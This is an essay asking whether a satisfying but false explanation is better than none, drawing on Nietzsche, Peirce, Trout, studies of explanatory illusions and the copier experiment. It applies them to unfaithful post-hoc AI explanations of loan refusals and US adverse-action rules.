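# Can a satisfying but false explanation be better than none? The question and its bearing on explanations of AI behaviour

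## The question and the terms it needs

An explanation tells people why something happened. Some false explanations still satisfy the people who receive them, and philosophers have asked since at least the nineteenth century whether such an explanation is better than none. Psychologists have since studied how people continue to reason with causes that turn out to be wrong. The question has become practical for builders of artificial intelligence because software can now give a fluent reason for almost any decision a computer makes, and that reason may not be the actual one.

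In an invented case, a woman applies for a loan. The lender scores applications with a machine learning model, a program that learned how to score them from the records of past borrowers, and refuses her because of her score. The reason shown on her screen is "debt too high". Her debts made almost no difference, and she would have got the loan with the same debts and a postcode two miles away. But she doesn't know this. She owes money on a car, so the reason makes sense to her, and she closes the page satisfied that she understands what happened.

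The true reason would presumably have served her better than a false one or none, but the harder comparison is between the false reason and none. With the false reason, she may spend a year paying off the car, apply again and be refused again. She will not complain, because nothing seems wrong. A bare refusal might have annoyed her enough to ring the lender. It might also have left her with a guess of her own that was no better than the false reason, and acting on that guess could have harmed her more than a year of paying off debt.

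The case is more serious because the hidden factor is a postcode. Where people live correlates with race and income, so using a postcode can bring into a lending decision factors the law is meant to exclude. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported a Federal Reserve warning that the rent and employment records lenders use can also serve as proxies for unfair lending. Because the postcode was hidden, the applicant may have lost a ground for complaint as well as a fact about the decision.

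American lenders may not choose to give a false reason for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes an official commentary on the notices that lenders must send when they refuse credit. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, but must name it even if she will see no connection with her creditworthiness. The commentary gives "age of automobile" as an example. The reasons must therefore be accurate even if they don't satisfy her. The CFPB (2023) also considered a case very close to the invented one, in which a lender using AI ticks a reason on a sample form that does not accurately identify why it refused credit.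 The commentary's wording prohibits this, but does not settle whether the applicant in the invented case is worse off with her false reason than she would be with none.

### Nietzsche and Peirce

In *Twilight of the Idols* (1888), the German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche summed up the appeal of false explanations in one line. Richard Polt translates it as "some explanation is better than none"; Anthony Ludovici's older translation, *The Twilight of the Idols* (1911), has "any explanation is better than none at all". The line comes from the discussion of imaginary causes in the chapter "The Four Great Errors". Nietzsche presents it as the principle that leads people into this error, although it reads like advice when quoted alone.

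Nietzsche thought that an unfamiliar event brings danger and worry, and that people's first instinct is to get rid of the worry. Tracing the event back to something familiar does this at once and also gives a feeling of power. People are therefore not strict about which explanation they accept. The first one that makes the event seem familiar feels so good that they treat the pleasure as evidence that it is true. His example is a sleeper who hears a distant cannon shot and dreams a story leading up to it. The dreamer makes up the cause after hearing the shot, but experiences the cause first. Nietzsche thought waking people do the same with their moods and bodily feelings. They remember the explanation they used last time, until one kind crowds out the rest and a banker thinks at once of business, a Christian of sin. This habit, he wrote, "actually inhibits and even excludes an investigation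 of the cause".

This is armchair psychology, with examples as evidence. Nietzsche's complaint in this chapter is only that comfort is no sign of truth and that people who have found comfort stop looking. He does not deny that the relief is real, and he did not think false beliefs always harm the people who have them. Ludovici's preface quotes his remark from another book that "a belief might be false and yet life-preserving".

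*The Fixation of Belief*, an 1877 essay by the American philosopher Charles Peirce, explains why people stop inquiring. Peirce describes doubt as an uneasy state that people struggle to leave, and belief as a calm one that they want to keep. He calls the struggle inquiry. Since only doubt starts inquiry, it ends when the doubt does. A firm belief leaves people "entirely satisfied", even if it is false. Peirce anticipated the objection that people want a true opinion, not just any opinion. He answers that people all think their own beliefs are true, so wanting a true belief amounts to wanting a belief they will think is true. The applicant fits this account. While she wonders why the lender refused her, she has a motive to ask. Once she blames her debts, she no longer has that motive, and she can't tell from how the belief feels that it is wrong.

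In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, participants who trusted the system more made less use of the underlying evidence (a correlation of −0.29) and more use of the system's explanations (0.26). One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The correlations are weak and do not establish the direction of influence, but they are what Peirce would lead one to expect.

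Peirce asks why people should not simply pick an answer they like and repeat it to themselves, and he concedes more to this policy than most philosophers would. If death is annihilation, the man who is sure of heaven has a "cheap pleasure" that no disappointment will follow. But the policy fails in practice because other people think differently. It occurs to the believer that their opinions may be as good as his, and his doubt returns. Beliefs that a state enforces last longer, but they weaken in the same way once some citizens notice that other countries believe otherwise. Peirce therefore recommends the method of science, which makes belief depend on something that human thinking cannot alter. Readers have noticed a tension here, since he first makes the settling of opinion the only object of inquiry and then prefers one way of settling it because it leads to the facts. For the applicant,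 the comfort of a false explanation may last only until a colleague with larger debts and a better address gets the loan.

### Three separate questions

Nietzsche's line is about what people prefer. Whether they are better off getting it, and whether it is acceptable for someone else to give it to them, are separate questions. Writers on the subject easily shift between the three.

The best-known evidence on preference comes from experiments in which information is given and then withdrawn. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* describes the standard design. Participants read a report of an event such as a warehouse fire. Some are told that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused it, and later that this was wrong. Others are told about the liquids but get no correction, or never hear of them. When asked what could have caused the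 explosions, people who read the correction still tend to mention the liquids, although they remember the details of the report well enough. They rely on the false cause less than people who got no correction, but often more than people who never heard of it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes a similar case, in which a report blames a company's toxic waste for dead fish at a waterworks and later clears the company, but readers still hold it responsible.

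One reason, according to *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, is that a correction that removes a cause without supplying another leaves people with an incomplete account of what happened, so they keep using the discarded cause. This looks much like Nietzsche's principle. The same review also lists more ordinary causes: people recall the false statement without its correction, and repetition makes the statement familiar. The effect is therefore not purely a measure of how much people dislike an incomplete account.

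Explanations also raise people's ratings of trust. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants decided on loan applications with the help of AI systems, 15 scenarios for each system, and then rated their trust. The average was 2.98 with no explanation, 3.51 with a basic one and 4.22 with an interactive one. Novices responded most to the mere presence of an explanation. While these participants made the decisions, *To justify or excuse*, a meta-analysis of 54 samples, covers people affected by decisions. It found that explanations had strong effects on how fairly people felt treated and how they responded. Explanations helped more after unfavourable outcomes, such as a refusal, and excuses worked better than justifications. Neither study's results separate true explanations from false ones, so it is quite possible that a false explanation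 would produce much of the same goodwill.

Whether people are better off is harder to establish, because "better off" covers several things that don't always occur together. The applicant feels better, but she also knows less than she thinks she does, and she will act on her belief, perhaps usefully. It matters a good deal whether people ever act on a belief in a way that could contradict it. Peirce's man who is sure of heaven never does, but the applicant will when she reapplies. She could be content on the day of the refusal and still waste a year.

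Even if the false reason does leave her better off, it doesn't follow that the lender may give it to her. A person who comforts herself with a guess answers to nobody, but the lender has an interest in her not complaining, and it knows, or could try to find out, what the model did. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) raises the general worry that a convincing but inaccurate explanation may deceive users into believing that a model follows a rationale when it does not. A lender that passes on such an explanation in good faith has not lied, but the applicant is no better informed than if it had.

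### Silence and "I don't know"

The comparison also depends on what the applicant would get instead of the false reason. "No explanation" can mean that the lender refuses her and says nothing more, which leaves her to guess both the reason and why nobody gave one. It can also mean that the lender admits it cannot tell which details led the model to refuse her application. She then knows that the question is open and that the lender cannot account for its own decision.

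Admitting that we don't know why something is so can weaken the belief that it is so. In an experiment in *Varieties of Ignorance*, participants judged how confident they would remain in a belief if a trusted expert said that the "how and why" of it was unknown, or was a mystery. They expected to be less confident in their scientific beliefs, such as that exercise keeps you healthy, than in their religious ones. For the scientific beliefs, "mystery" lowered expected confidence no more than "unknown" did. The participants were only predicting their own reactions, and the beliefs were about health and religion rather than credit. But if the effect carries over, "we don't know why" would lead the applicant to doubt the refusal itself, and she would be right to doubt it.

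Admitting ignorance need not make a speaker less credible, either. *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue to their credibility* found that by about the age of five, children consider whether a person's confidence matched what she was in a position to know, and they favoured a confident speaker less when she had been uninformed. The children had to choose between a confident person and a hesitant one, so the experiment cannot show whether they trusted justified hesitation or distrusted unjustified confidence. The paper also cites Kominsky, Langthorne and Keil's distinction between "mere ignorance", of something one could in principle know, and "virtuous ignorance", of something one could not know.

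It is unclear which of these a lender could plead. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022) addressed lenders whose algorithms prevent them from identifying the specific reasons for a refusal. The bureau withdrew that circular in May 2025, but the bureau's commentary on refusal notices does not exempt a lender who cannot identify those reasons.

### Explanation, faithfulness and plausibility

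An explanation, more exactly, is an answer to a why-question that purports to name what produced the thing in question. It is satisfying if it leaves its receiver feeling that she understands the matter, whether or not she does. It is accurate if it correctly states what produced the thing. "Age of automobile" may be accurate and satisfy nobody. (Explanations can also fail to be accurate in several ways, from invention to deliberate simplification, and these need not deserve the same verdict.)

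With an old-fashioned points system, a lender can explain a decision accurately by using the same numbers it used to decide. The CFPB's commentary describes one acceptable method. For each factor, the lender takes the average points of applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, subtracts the points this applicant got, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. Suppose an applicant has 90 points for debt against an average of 100, and 20 for postcode against an average of 80. Her shortfalls are 10 points for debt and 60 for postcode, so the notice has to name the postcode.

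A machine learning model usually has no such list. Its builders supply examples, in this case past loans and whether the borrowers repaid, instead of writing the scoring rules. A training procedure then adjusts a large set of internal numbers until the model's outputs fit the examples. Each output depends on many of those numbers together, and a postcode may count heavily for one applicant and hardly at all for the next. A common remedy is a post-hoc explanation, an account produced afterwards by a method separate from the computation that gave the output.

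Two terms for judging such accounts have become standard, and Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on programs that process language, defines both. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. The paper's example is an extra component that is trained on reasons people have written and then writes a reason for each of the model's decisions. The component learns to write similar reasons, but nothing guarantees that they match what the model did. If it were trained on loan officers' letters, it would write "debt too high" whenever a loan officer probably would have, even if debt had not affected the model's decision.

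Faithfulness is also different from giving a good argument for the answer. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) takes this distinction from the researcher Camburu. The applicant's debts may be too high, and a careful human officer might have refused her for that reason. The reason on her screen would still be unfaithful, because the model based its refusal on something else.

Plausibility is close to satisfaction, though a person can find a reason convincing and still not feel that she understands. Plausibility is far easier to measure than faithfulness. Researchers can ask users whether an explanation convinces them or, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes, compare the words it highlights with those that people marked as important. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that because nobody can directly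 observe a model's decision process, researchers assess faithfulness through indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it. A developer who works on what is easy to measure will therefore make explanations more convincing without necessarily making them more faithful. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations* treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue because the system and its user no longer have the same incentives once the goal is to convince.

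Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason, and believes the program used that reason. They write that a plausible but unfaithful reason "may be the worst-case scenario". This is a judgement about the stakes, which they do not test against the case of a judge who sees only the prediction. That judge would at least know that the reasons were missing. Experiments can measure whether knowing this changes what people decide.

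## The feeling of understanding and why it can mislead

The refused applicant closed the page because she felt that she understood. Part of that feeling is the relief from unease that Nietzsche and Peirce described. Another part is a sense that she can use the reason to tell a friend why the lender turned her down and to predict what will happen if she pays off the car. In *The seductions of clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2021) describes the pleasure people feel when separate facts suddenly make sense together, and when they can then explain things easily. Debt was not the real reason, but both pleasures would feel the same to her if it had been.

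Several things make an explanation more satisfying without making it more accurate. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* collects findings that people prefer longer explanations and explanations with more causes. They also like to hear that a natural phenomenon has a purpose, even when it has none, and they prefer explanations that give the phenomenon a name, even an uninformative one. According to the research Nguyen cites, people more readily believe a statement in a legible typeface, or an idea they have met before. "Debt too high" is a short explanation, but it is a familiar one, because most people have heard of someone who couldn't borrow because they owed too much.

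### Trout's case against the feeling

In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), the American philosopher of science J. D. Trout argued that scientists and laypeople use the feeling of understanding to tell good explanations from bad ones, and that it is a poor tool for this. He holds that an explanation is good if it describes the real causes accurately. On that assumption, he first argues that the feeling is not sufficient for a good explanation, because people have had it about explanations that were badly wrong. The alchemists surely had it, and so did the ancient physician Galen when he attributed a patient's melancholy to black bile. In a later article, *Start Making Sense* (2016), Trout adds the medieval theory that foul air causes disease, which for a time gave people a sense of understanding just as the germ theory does now.

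The feeling is not necessary either. Trout points out that a person can know the physical principle that keeps an aeroplane up, and know that it applies, without any feeling of insight. He also cites experiments in which people listened to words from several speakers over some days and later recognised words faster in the familiar voices, though they had no idea they had been learning voices. That example is about learning rather than explaining, so it supports him less directly, but it is hardly needed, given true reasons as baffling as "age of automobile".

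A feeling that is neither necessary nor sufficient for an accurate explanation could still be a useful sign of one if it accompanied accurate explanations more often than inaccurate ones. Trout denies that it does, and he traces much of the feeling to two biases that have little to do with accuracy.

Hindsight is one reason the feeling of understanding can mislead. Before President Nixon's 1972 trip to China and the Soviet Union, the psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trip, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People tended to remember their forecasts as better than they had been, and after three to six months 84% of them showed this bias. Anyone who explains an event also already knows the outcome, which has come to seem inevitable. Trout suggests demonstrating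 this by telling a colleague the opposite of what a famous experiment found, waiting for the colleague to explain why that was obvious, and then revealing the real result.

The other bias is overconfidence. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people factual questions, such as what the most common cause of death in the United States is, and had them state the odds that their answers were right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, or about 99% certainty, they were right 73% of the time. When they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and a million to 1, they were right 85% to 90% of the time. Trout thinks the settled feeling of understanding is confidence of this kind, and that it may prompt a "stopping rule" by which people who feel they know the causes stop looking for others.

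These figures only partly support Trout's argument. The people in the experiment were far too confident, but they were right more often when they were more confident, so their confidence was still some guide to accuracy. For his stronger claim, that the feeling does not even correlate with accuracy, Trout has to rely on the history of science, and he does not count how often the feeling was right or wrong there. He grants that Darwin found natural selection satisfying too. The experiments also did not test answers to why-questions, only remembered forecasts and answers to factual questions. Trout sees no reason why answers to why-questions should be different, and he may be right.

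### How well people understand a zip

More direct evidence appeared in the same year. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil asked people how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated themselves on all 48 items. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them. Next, they tried a question that only someone who knew the mechanism could answer, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

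In several versions of the experiment, people rated their understanding lower after writing the explanations than before. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, and other researchers have since found it in experts and children.

Some of the illusion may come from people answering an easier question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* notes that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect it, not how short-range radio waves behave. Similarly, a person who does up a zip every morning may be rating their ability to use it. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon can also expose the illusion.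 This suggests that writing an explanation works partly by lowering people's confidence in general, not only by showing them a particular gap. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, the illusion may also come from people believing they already know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI.

In *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010), Keil concluded, fairly hopefully, that although laypeople's understanding is coarse and full of gaps, and most people overestimate it, scientists may not be so different, and science works anyway. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), Ylikoski took the same experiments as a reason to worry about scientists' understanding.

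Asking people for a step-by-step explanation is an easy way to reduce false confidence, but it works by exposing gaps, and a false explanation need not have any. Someone explaining how a zip works soon runs out of things to say. The applicant, however, could give every step of her false explanation: she owes money on a car, people with debts are more likely to miss payments, and lenders therefore mark them down.

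### De Regt's objection and Trout's reply

The philosopher Henk de Regt thought Trout had rejected too much. In *Discussion note* (2004), de Regt accused him of denouncing understanding as irrelevant, if not dangerous, to the pursuit of knowledge. De Regt defended a pragmatic kind of understanding that he thought did matter to that pursuit. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* (Newman, 2012) describes the view as de Regt later developed it. A student may know Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of air to its pressure, and also know the relevant facts about an aeroplane. If she cannot combine them to explain why the plane stays up, de Regt says she lacks a skill. On this view, scientists find a theory intelligible when its qualities help them use it to construct explanations. The test is whether they can see roughly what follows from the theory without doing the exact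 calculations.

In *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* (2005), Trout replied that de Regt had misread him. He had attacked only counterfeit understanding, in which people feel they understand something but lack an accurate account of it. Newman lists Trout's conditions for genuine understanding: the belief must be at least approximately true, the person must have enough related knowledge, and a reliable process must have produced the belief. On this account, Joseph Priestley did not understand combustion, which he explained by a substance called phlogiston, but Newton did understand ballistics, because his mechanics, though strictly false, is close enough to the truth.

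Newman objects to both Trout and De Regt. A novice could meet Trout's conditions by memorising the law of refraction and the fact that rainbows follow from it, without knowing why they follow. De Regt asks too much, since plenty of people can follow an explanation of flight without being able to derive anything themselves.

The reply seems to me—

rightly or wrongly—to meet the charge, because a skill is not a feeling, and Trout's complaint was about the feeling. What remains in dispute is whether understanding requires truth or only successful use. The applicant's case shows how the two can separate. She draws consequences from her false reason fluently enough: pay off the car, apply again, get the loan. Only the last of them depends on how the lender really decides, and it is wrong.

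### Clarity as a signal to stop

Nguyen accepts that the feeling of clarity doesn't always match real understanding, but thinks people rely on it because they don't have time to investigate every question fully. They need a rough sign that they have thought enough about one question and can move on to the next. They keep thinking while they are confused and stop once the matter seems clear, so he calls clarity a "thought-terminating heuristic" (a heuristic is a rule of thumb). Trout would have people ignore the feeling and judge a theory by how well it predicts. Nguyen thinks this suits science, where work on a question can continue for generations, but not somebody who has to decide how to vote.

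If people stop examining an idea once it feels clear, then anyone who can make an idea feel clear can stop them before they find its faults. Manipulators also have an advantage over honest explainers because they don't have to get things right. They can choose whatever idea pleases people most, and it only has to hold up until people stop examining it. Nguyen's main example is the conspiracy theory, which explains many events with little effort. He quotes a believer in a flat Earth who told CNN, "You feel like you've got a better handle on life". Some of these theories also explain why critics object to them. If the press is corrupt, according to a theory, then believers expect it to object, and explaining its objections away makes things feel a little clearer again.

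This can happen without anyone intending it. Universities count citations and average students' grades for sensible administrative reasons, but the numbers are so easy to handle that scholars and students start to judge their own work by them. A lender's list of standard reasons for refusal could have the same effect, even if nobody at the lender wants to deceive.

Nguyen presents the idea as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. His main argument is that it ties together observations from psychology, sociology and history. That gives it some support, but by his own account people should be slow to trust neat, unifying explanations.

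A feeling that signals when to stop inquiring is useful only if it is right often enough. Nguyen cites an analysis by Reber and Unkelbach, who concluded that ease of thinking is a good guide to truth when people meet more true statements than false ones, and a better guide the higher the ratio. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a true explanation feels clear 80% of the time and a false one 40% of the time. If 80 of every 100 explanations a person meets are true, then 64 true ones and 8 false ones will feel clear, so about 89% of those that feel clear will be true. If only 20 in 100 are true, 16 true ones and 32 false ones will feel clear, so only a third of those that feel clear will be true.

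The feeling of understanding can also fail as a signal where most explanations are true. Suppose 80 out of 100 explanations are true, and 80% of the true ones feel clear. If somebody learns to make false explanations feel clear just as often, 64 true ones and 16 false ones will feel clear. A person who believes only the clear ones will then be right 80% of the time, the same as if she believed all 100. Software that writes equally fluent reasons whether or not they are correct would have this effect even if nobody were trying to manipulate her. How much error she can tolerate depends on how bad it would be for her to stop looking for a better explanation too early.

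Nguyen suggests becoming suspicious of ideas that are too easy to accept, much as people have learned to be suspicious of snacks that taste a little too good. People can change their rules of thumb when they see them fail, but they don't always notice the failure. Collapsing bridges reveal a bad theory of bridge-building, but moral views have no such test. The applicant's false reason can be tested, but only if she applies again.

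### Irrelevant neuroscience

Experiments with brain science give some idea of how closely people's satisfaction with an explanation follows its quality. Deena Weisberg and colleagues ran the first in 2008. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. Participants read about a psychological finding and rated how satisfying an explanation of it was. One such finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation said that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view. The bad one said that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only repeats the finding. Some versions also had a sentence about brain scans and frontal lobe circuitry, which added nothing to either explanation.

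The 2008 experiments involved 81 novices, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts. All three groups rated the good explanations above the bad ones. The irrelevant sentence raised the novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations, but not the experts'. The experts found good explanations less satisfying when the sentence was included.

The extra sentence about neuroscience also made the explanations longer, so Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, varied length and neuroscience separately. On a scale from −3 to +3, explanations with neuroscience averaged 0.34 and those without it 0.11. Long explanations averaged 0.34 and short ones 0.12, and the two effects were independent. Quality made about three times as much difference as either, with averages of 0.58 for good explanations and −0.13 for bad ones. In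 a second study, 255 people choosing between a good explanation and a bad one generally picked the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned the brain.

Later results are mixed. In an online experiment with 430 people, Väth and colleagues again found that irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. They also ran a classroom version with 887 students between 2008 and 2022, using a single finding and a scale from −2 to +2. In that version, the neuroscience sentence lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28. They cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants that found a mild but highly significant effect on laypeople.

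The evidence for related effects is weaker. Michael and colleagues (2013) pooled ten experiments of their own with an earlier one and found that a picture of a brain makes people little or no more likely to agree with an article. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, tested whether irrelevant jargon from other sciences, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological, has the same appeal. Three preregistered experiments showed no such effect. Prior belief may matter more than brain pictures or jargon. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, found that people judged a neuroscience study sound when they liked its result and criticised the same study when they did not. Weisberg and colleagues object that this experiment had no comparison version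 without neuroscience.

In these experiments, satisfaction loosely follows quality. Väth and colleagues were struck by how small the gap was: good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, and some experienced academics rated mere repetition highly. But the bad explanations were circular, which a careful reader can notice without knowing any psychology, whereas noticing that a cause is false requires knowing something about the real one.

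### Reasons at the copier

The most famous experiment on empty explanations measured what people did, not how satisfied they were. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) tested whether people attend to the content of a reason or only to its form. An experimenter approached 120 people at a copying machine in a university library in New York, just before they paid, and asked to go first. Some heard only the request, "May I use the xerox machine?" Others also heard "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing new, or "because I'm in a rush". The experimenter had 5 or 20 pages to copy. The request counted as small if that was fewer than the other person had, and large if it was more.

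| Reason given | Agreed to a small request | Agreed to a large request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% (9 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Empty | 93% (14 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Real | 94% (15 of 16) | 42% (10 of 24) |

For a small request, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people were following a script of agreeing to a favour when given a reason, without taking in what the reason was. For a large request, the empty reason worked no better than none. The real reason seemed to help, though the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Langer and colleagues had predicted that the empty reason would stop working for a large request, because they thought people start to think when agreeing takes some effort.

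The striking result rests on a difference of five people, between 9 out of 15 and 14 out of 15. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, put the difference at 33 percentage points, with a standard error (a measure of the likely chance variation) of 14 points. With small and large requests combined, the empty reason gained 12.5 points, with a standard error of 11. The evidence that its effect differed between small and large requests is also weak, at 33 points with a standard error of 19. Business writers and some psychologists have nevertheless retold the study as proof that almost any "because" will do. Gelman says these data give little reason to believe that claim, though he does not say it is false.

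Attempts to repeat the result have given it little support. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1984) reports three studies at copying machines, with 82, 42 and 96 people. Fewer people gave way to someone who said "because I don't want to wait" than to someone who said "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the reason. Two of the studies included requests from the original experiment, and neither reproduced its result. Folkes did not copy the original conditions exactly, and Langer and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that "People are sometimes mindful and sometimes not". Irrational Labs, a behavioural science consultancy, describes a later trial in which teenagers had to wear a motion sensor for a week. Some received text reminders with a reason, such as "Because your participation is precious", and others received plain reminders. Including a reason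 made no reliable difference to how long they wore the sensor.

Researchers have since repeated the copier design with explanations from AI systems. In the original study, a person may have let the stranger go first because the favour was small and the stranger seemed polite, whether or not "I have to make copies" satisfied her as an explanation. If empty reasons really do work for small requests but not for large ones, an empty reason would do little to make an applicant accept a lender's refusal, because being refused a loan matters much more than waiting for someone to copy 20 pages.

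## False, ill-grounded, empty and idealised explanations

"Debt too high" named the wrong cause, so it was a false explanation. Explanations go wrong in other ways too. A guess about a cause made without evidence is ill-grounded, even if it happens to be right. An empty explanation has the form of a reason but gives the listener no new information. An idealised explanation contains falsehoods that its author included knowingly to show what matters. One explanation can fit several of these descriptions. If the lender's software printed "debt too high" only because loan officers often write it, the reason was ill-grounded as well as false.

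### Whether a false explanation explains anything

On the best-known modern account, a false explanation is not an explanation. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, treated an explanation as an argument whose conclusion describes what is to be explained. One of their examples is a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury dips before it rises, because the glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room inside. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than the glass. Anyone who knew the laws of expansion and the facts about the thermometer could have predicted the dip.

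Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for a correct explanation. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises, and the premises must include a general law that the argument needs, be testable in principle, and be true. The last condition means that the foul-air theory of disease never explained any illness. Hempel and Oppenheim considered replacing the truth condition with a requirement that the available evidence strongly support the premises. But then an account could be a correct explanation only until somebody found evidence against it. They thought people would rather say that it had never been correct, although it had once been reasonable to think so.

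Other philosophers required less of an explanation. In *The First Decade (1948-57)*, Salmon quotes Richard Braithwaite's 1953 definition of an explanation as an answer to a "Why?" question that "gives some intellectual satisfaction". The applicant's false reason would meet this definition. Salmon complains that Braithwaite never analysed what intellectual satisfaction is.

Suppose a detective blames a murder on the butler, who had a grudge and a nasty manner but is innocent. A reader put this example of a false explanation to the philosopher Marc Lange (2008), who replied that the butler cannot have caused the death if he did not kill the man. However, people compare rival theories by what each explains before they know which is true. Lange suggests this may be shorthand for "if the theory is true, it explains this".

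Other cases are harder to classify. A child who asks why people look like chimpanzees may be told that humans descended from apes. The example comes from the American philosopher Catherine Elgin, and *The Truth About Better Understanding?* (Ross, 2021) discusses it at length. Strictly speaking, Elgin says, the common ancestor of humans and the other great apes was not an ape. The answer is false, but it is far better than saying that humans descended from butterflies. A teacher who knows the difference may also choose the answer deliberately, which would make it idealised as well as false.

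If Hempel is right, the question of whether a false explanation can be better than none must be reworded, but it still needs an answer. He and Oppenheim used "potential explanans" for premises that would explain the outcome if they were true. "Debt too high" can supply such premises if the applicant adds a rule that the lender refuses anyone who owes more than a certain amount. She can still ask whether believing these premises leaves her better off than believing nothing. Because they imply predictions, she can also discover that they are false, for instance when a colleague with larger debts gets the loan.

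### Explanations without evidence

Hempel and Oppenheim distinguished whether an explanation is true from whether evidence supports it, and so also separated false explanations from ill-grounded ones. An old theory that fitted all the evidence of its day was not ill-grounded, even if it was false. A lucky guess is true but ill-grounded.

One of their examples, which they took from Edgar Zilsel, is a clear case of an ill-grounded explanation. After months of bombing, it seems natural that a town's morale should collapse. It seems just as natural that the town should become defiant. Someone who hears that morale collapsed, imagines being there and says that people were simply worn out may well be right. But the same person would have explained defiance with the same ease, so the feeling of seeing how it must have been is no evidence either way. (People also invent reasons for their own behaviour,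 which psychologists call confabulation.)

A critic's claim that the oddities of an artist's work stem from a type of neurosis is a borderline case. Hempel and Oppenheim allow that such a claim may contain significant clues. But it does not let anyone predict the oddities, and at best it suggests a correlation and a direction for further research. Whether the critic has enough evidence to count as explaining the work is a matter of degree.

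### The turned plate

Some explanations are empty, meaning they have too little content to be worth testing. Hempel and Oppenheim gave the example of biologists who explained life by an "entelechy", or vital force. They objected that nobody had any laws about entelechies, so nothing followed about how any living thing would behave. They did not object that an entelechy is invisible. A gravitational field is invisible too, but physicists have laws about how strong it is and how bodies move in it.

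A more disputed example comes from *Fake Explanations* (2007), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and reasoning. It retells a story from a collection of science jokes. A physics instructor shows students a metal plate next to a hot radiator. They touch it and find the side near the radiator cool and the far side warm. Asked why, they suggest air currents or strange metals, and Yudkowsky imagines one stammering something about heat conduction. The instructor had turned the plate round before they came in.

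Yudkowsky tests an answer like "heat conduction" by asking whether it rules anything out. He writes that "if you are equally good at explaining any outcome, you have zero knowledge". Someone who understood conduction would expect the near side to be warmer, perhaps with 95% confidence, and would take a cool near side as strong evidence that something else was happening. A student who would have said "heat conduction" whichever side was warm is in effect giving each outcome a 50% chance, like someone with no idea, and Yudkowsky thinks "magic" would have been just as good an answer.

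Some readers objected in the comments that heat conduction, unlike magic, is a well-understood mechanism with equations that anyone can test. If it is the wrong explanation of this plate, they argued, it is false rather than empty. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who knows the equations should see that they do not predict a warm far side. For anyone else, he said, the phrase is only a password that might please a teacher. He seems right about the stammering student, but the readers are right that the words have content. Whether an explanation is empty therefore depends partly on what the person using it would infer from it, and "heat conduction" is a borderline case.

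Another commenter pointed out that "trickery", the true answer, could also explain anything. The imagined physicist in Yudkowsky's essay avoids this problem by measuring the plate and concluding that somebody turned it two and a half minutes ago and that it is now returning to equilibrium. If so, the near side should be getting warmer, and if it isn't, the physicist is wrong.

The commenters also argued about whether the students should have said "I don't know". One proposed giving one mark for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and minus one for a wrong answer. A student who is right with probability p can then expect p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 marks from guessing, so guessing is worthwhile only if p is above 50%. If a wrong answer lost three marks, p would have to be above 75%. The same reasoning applies to a lender's guess about its own model, except that the applicant bears the harm if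 the guess is wrong.

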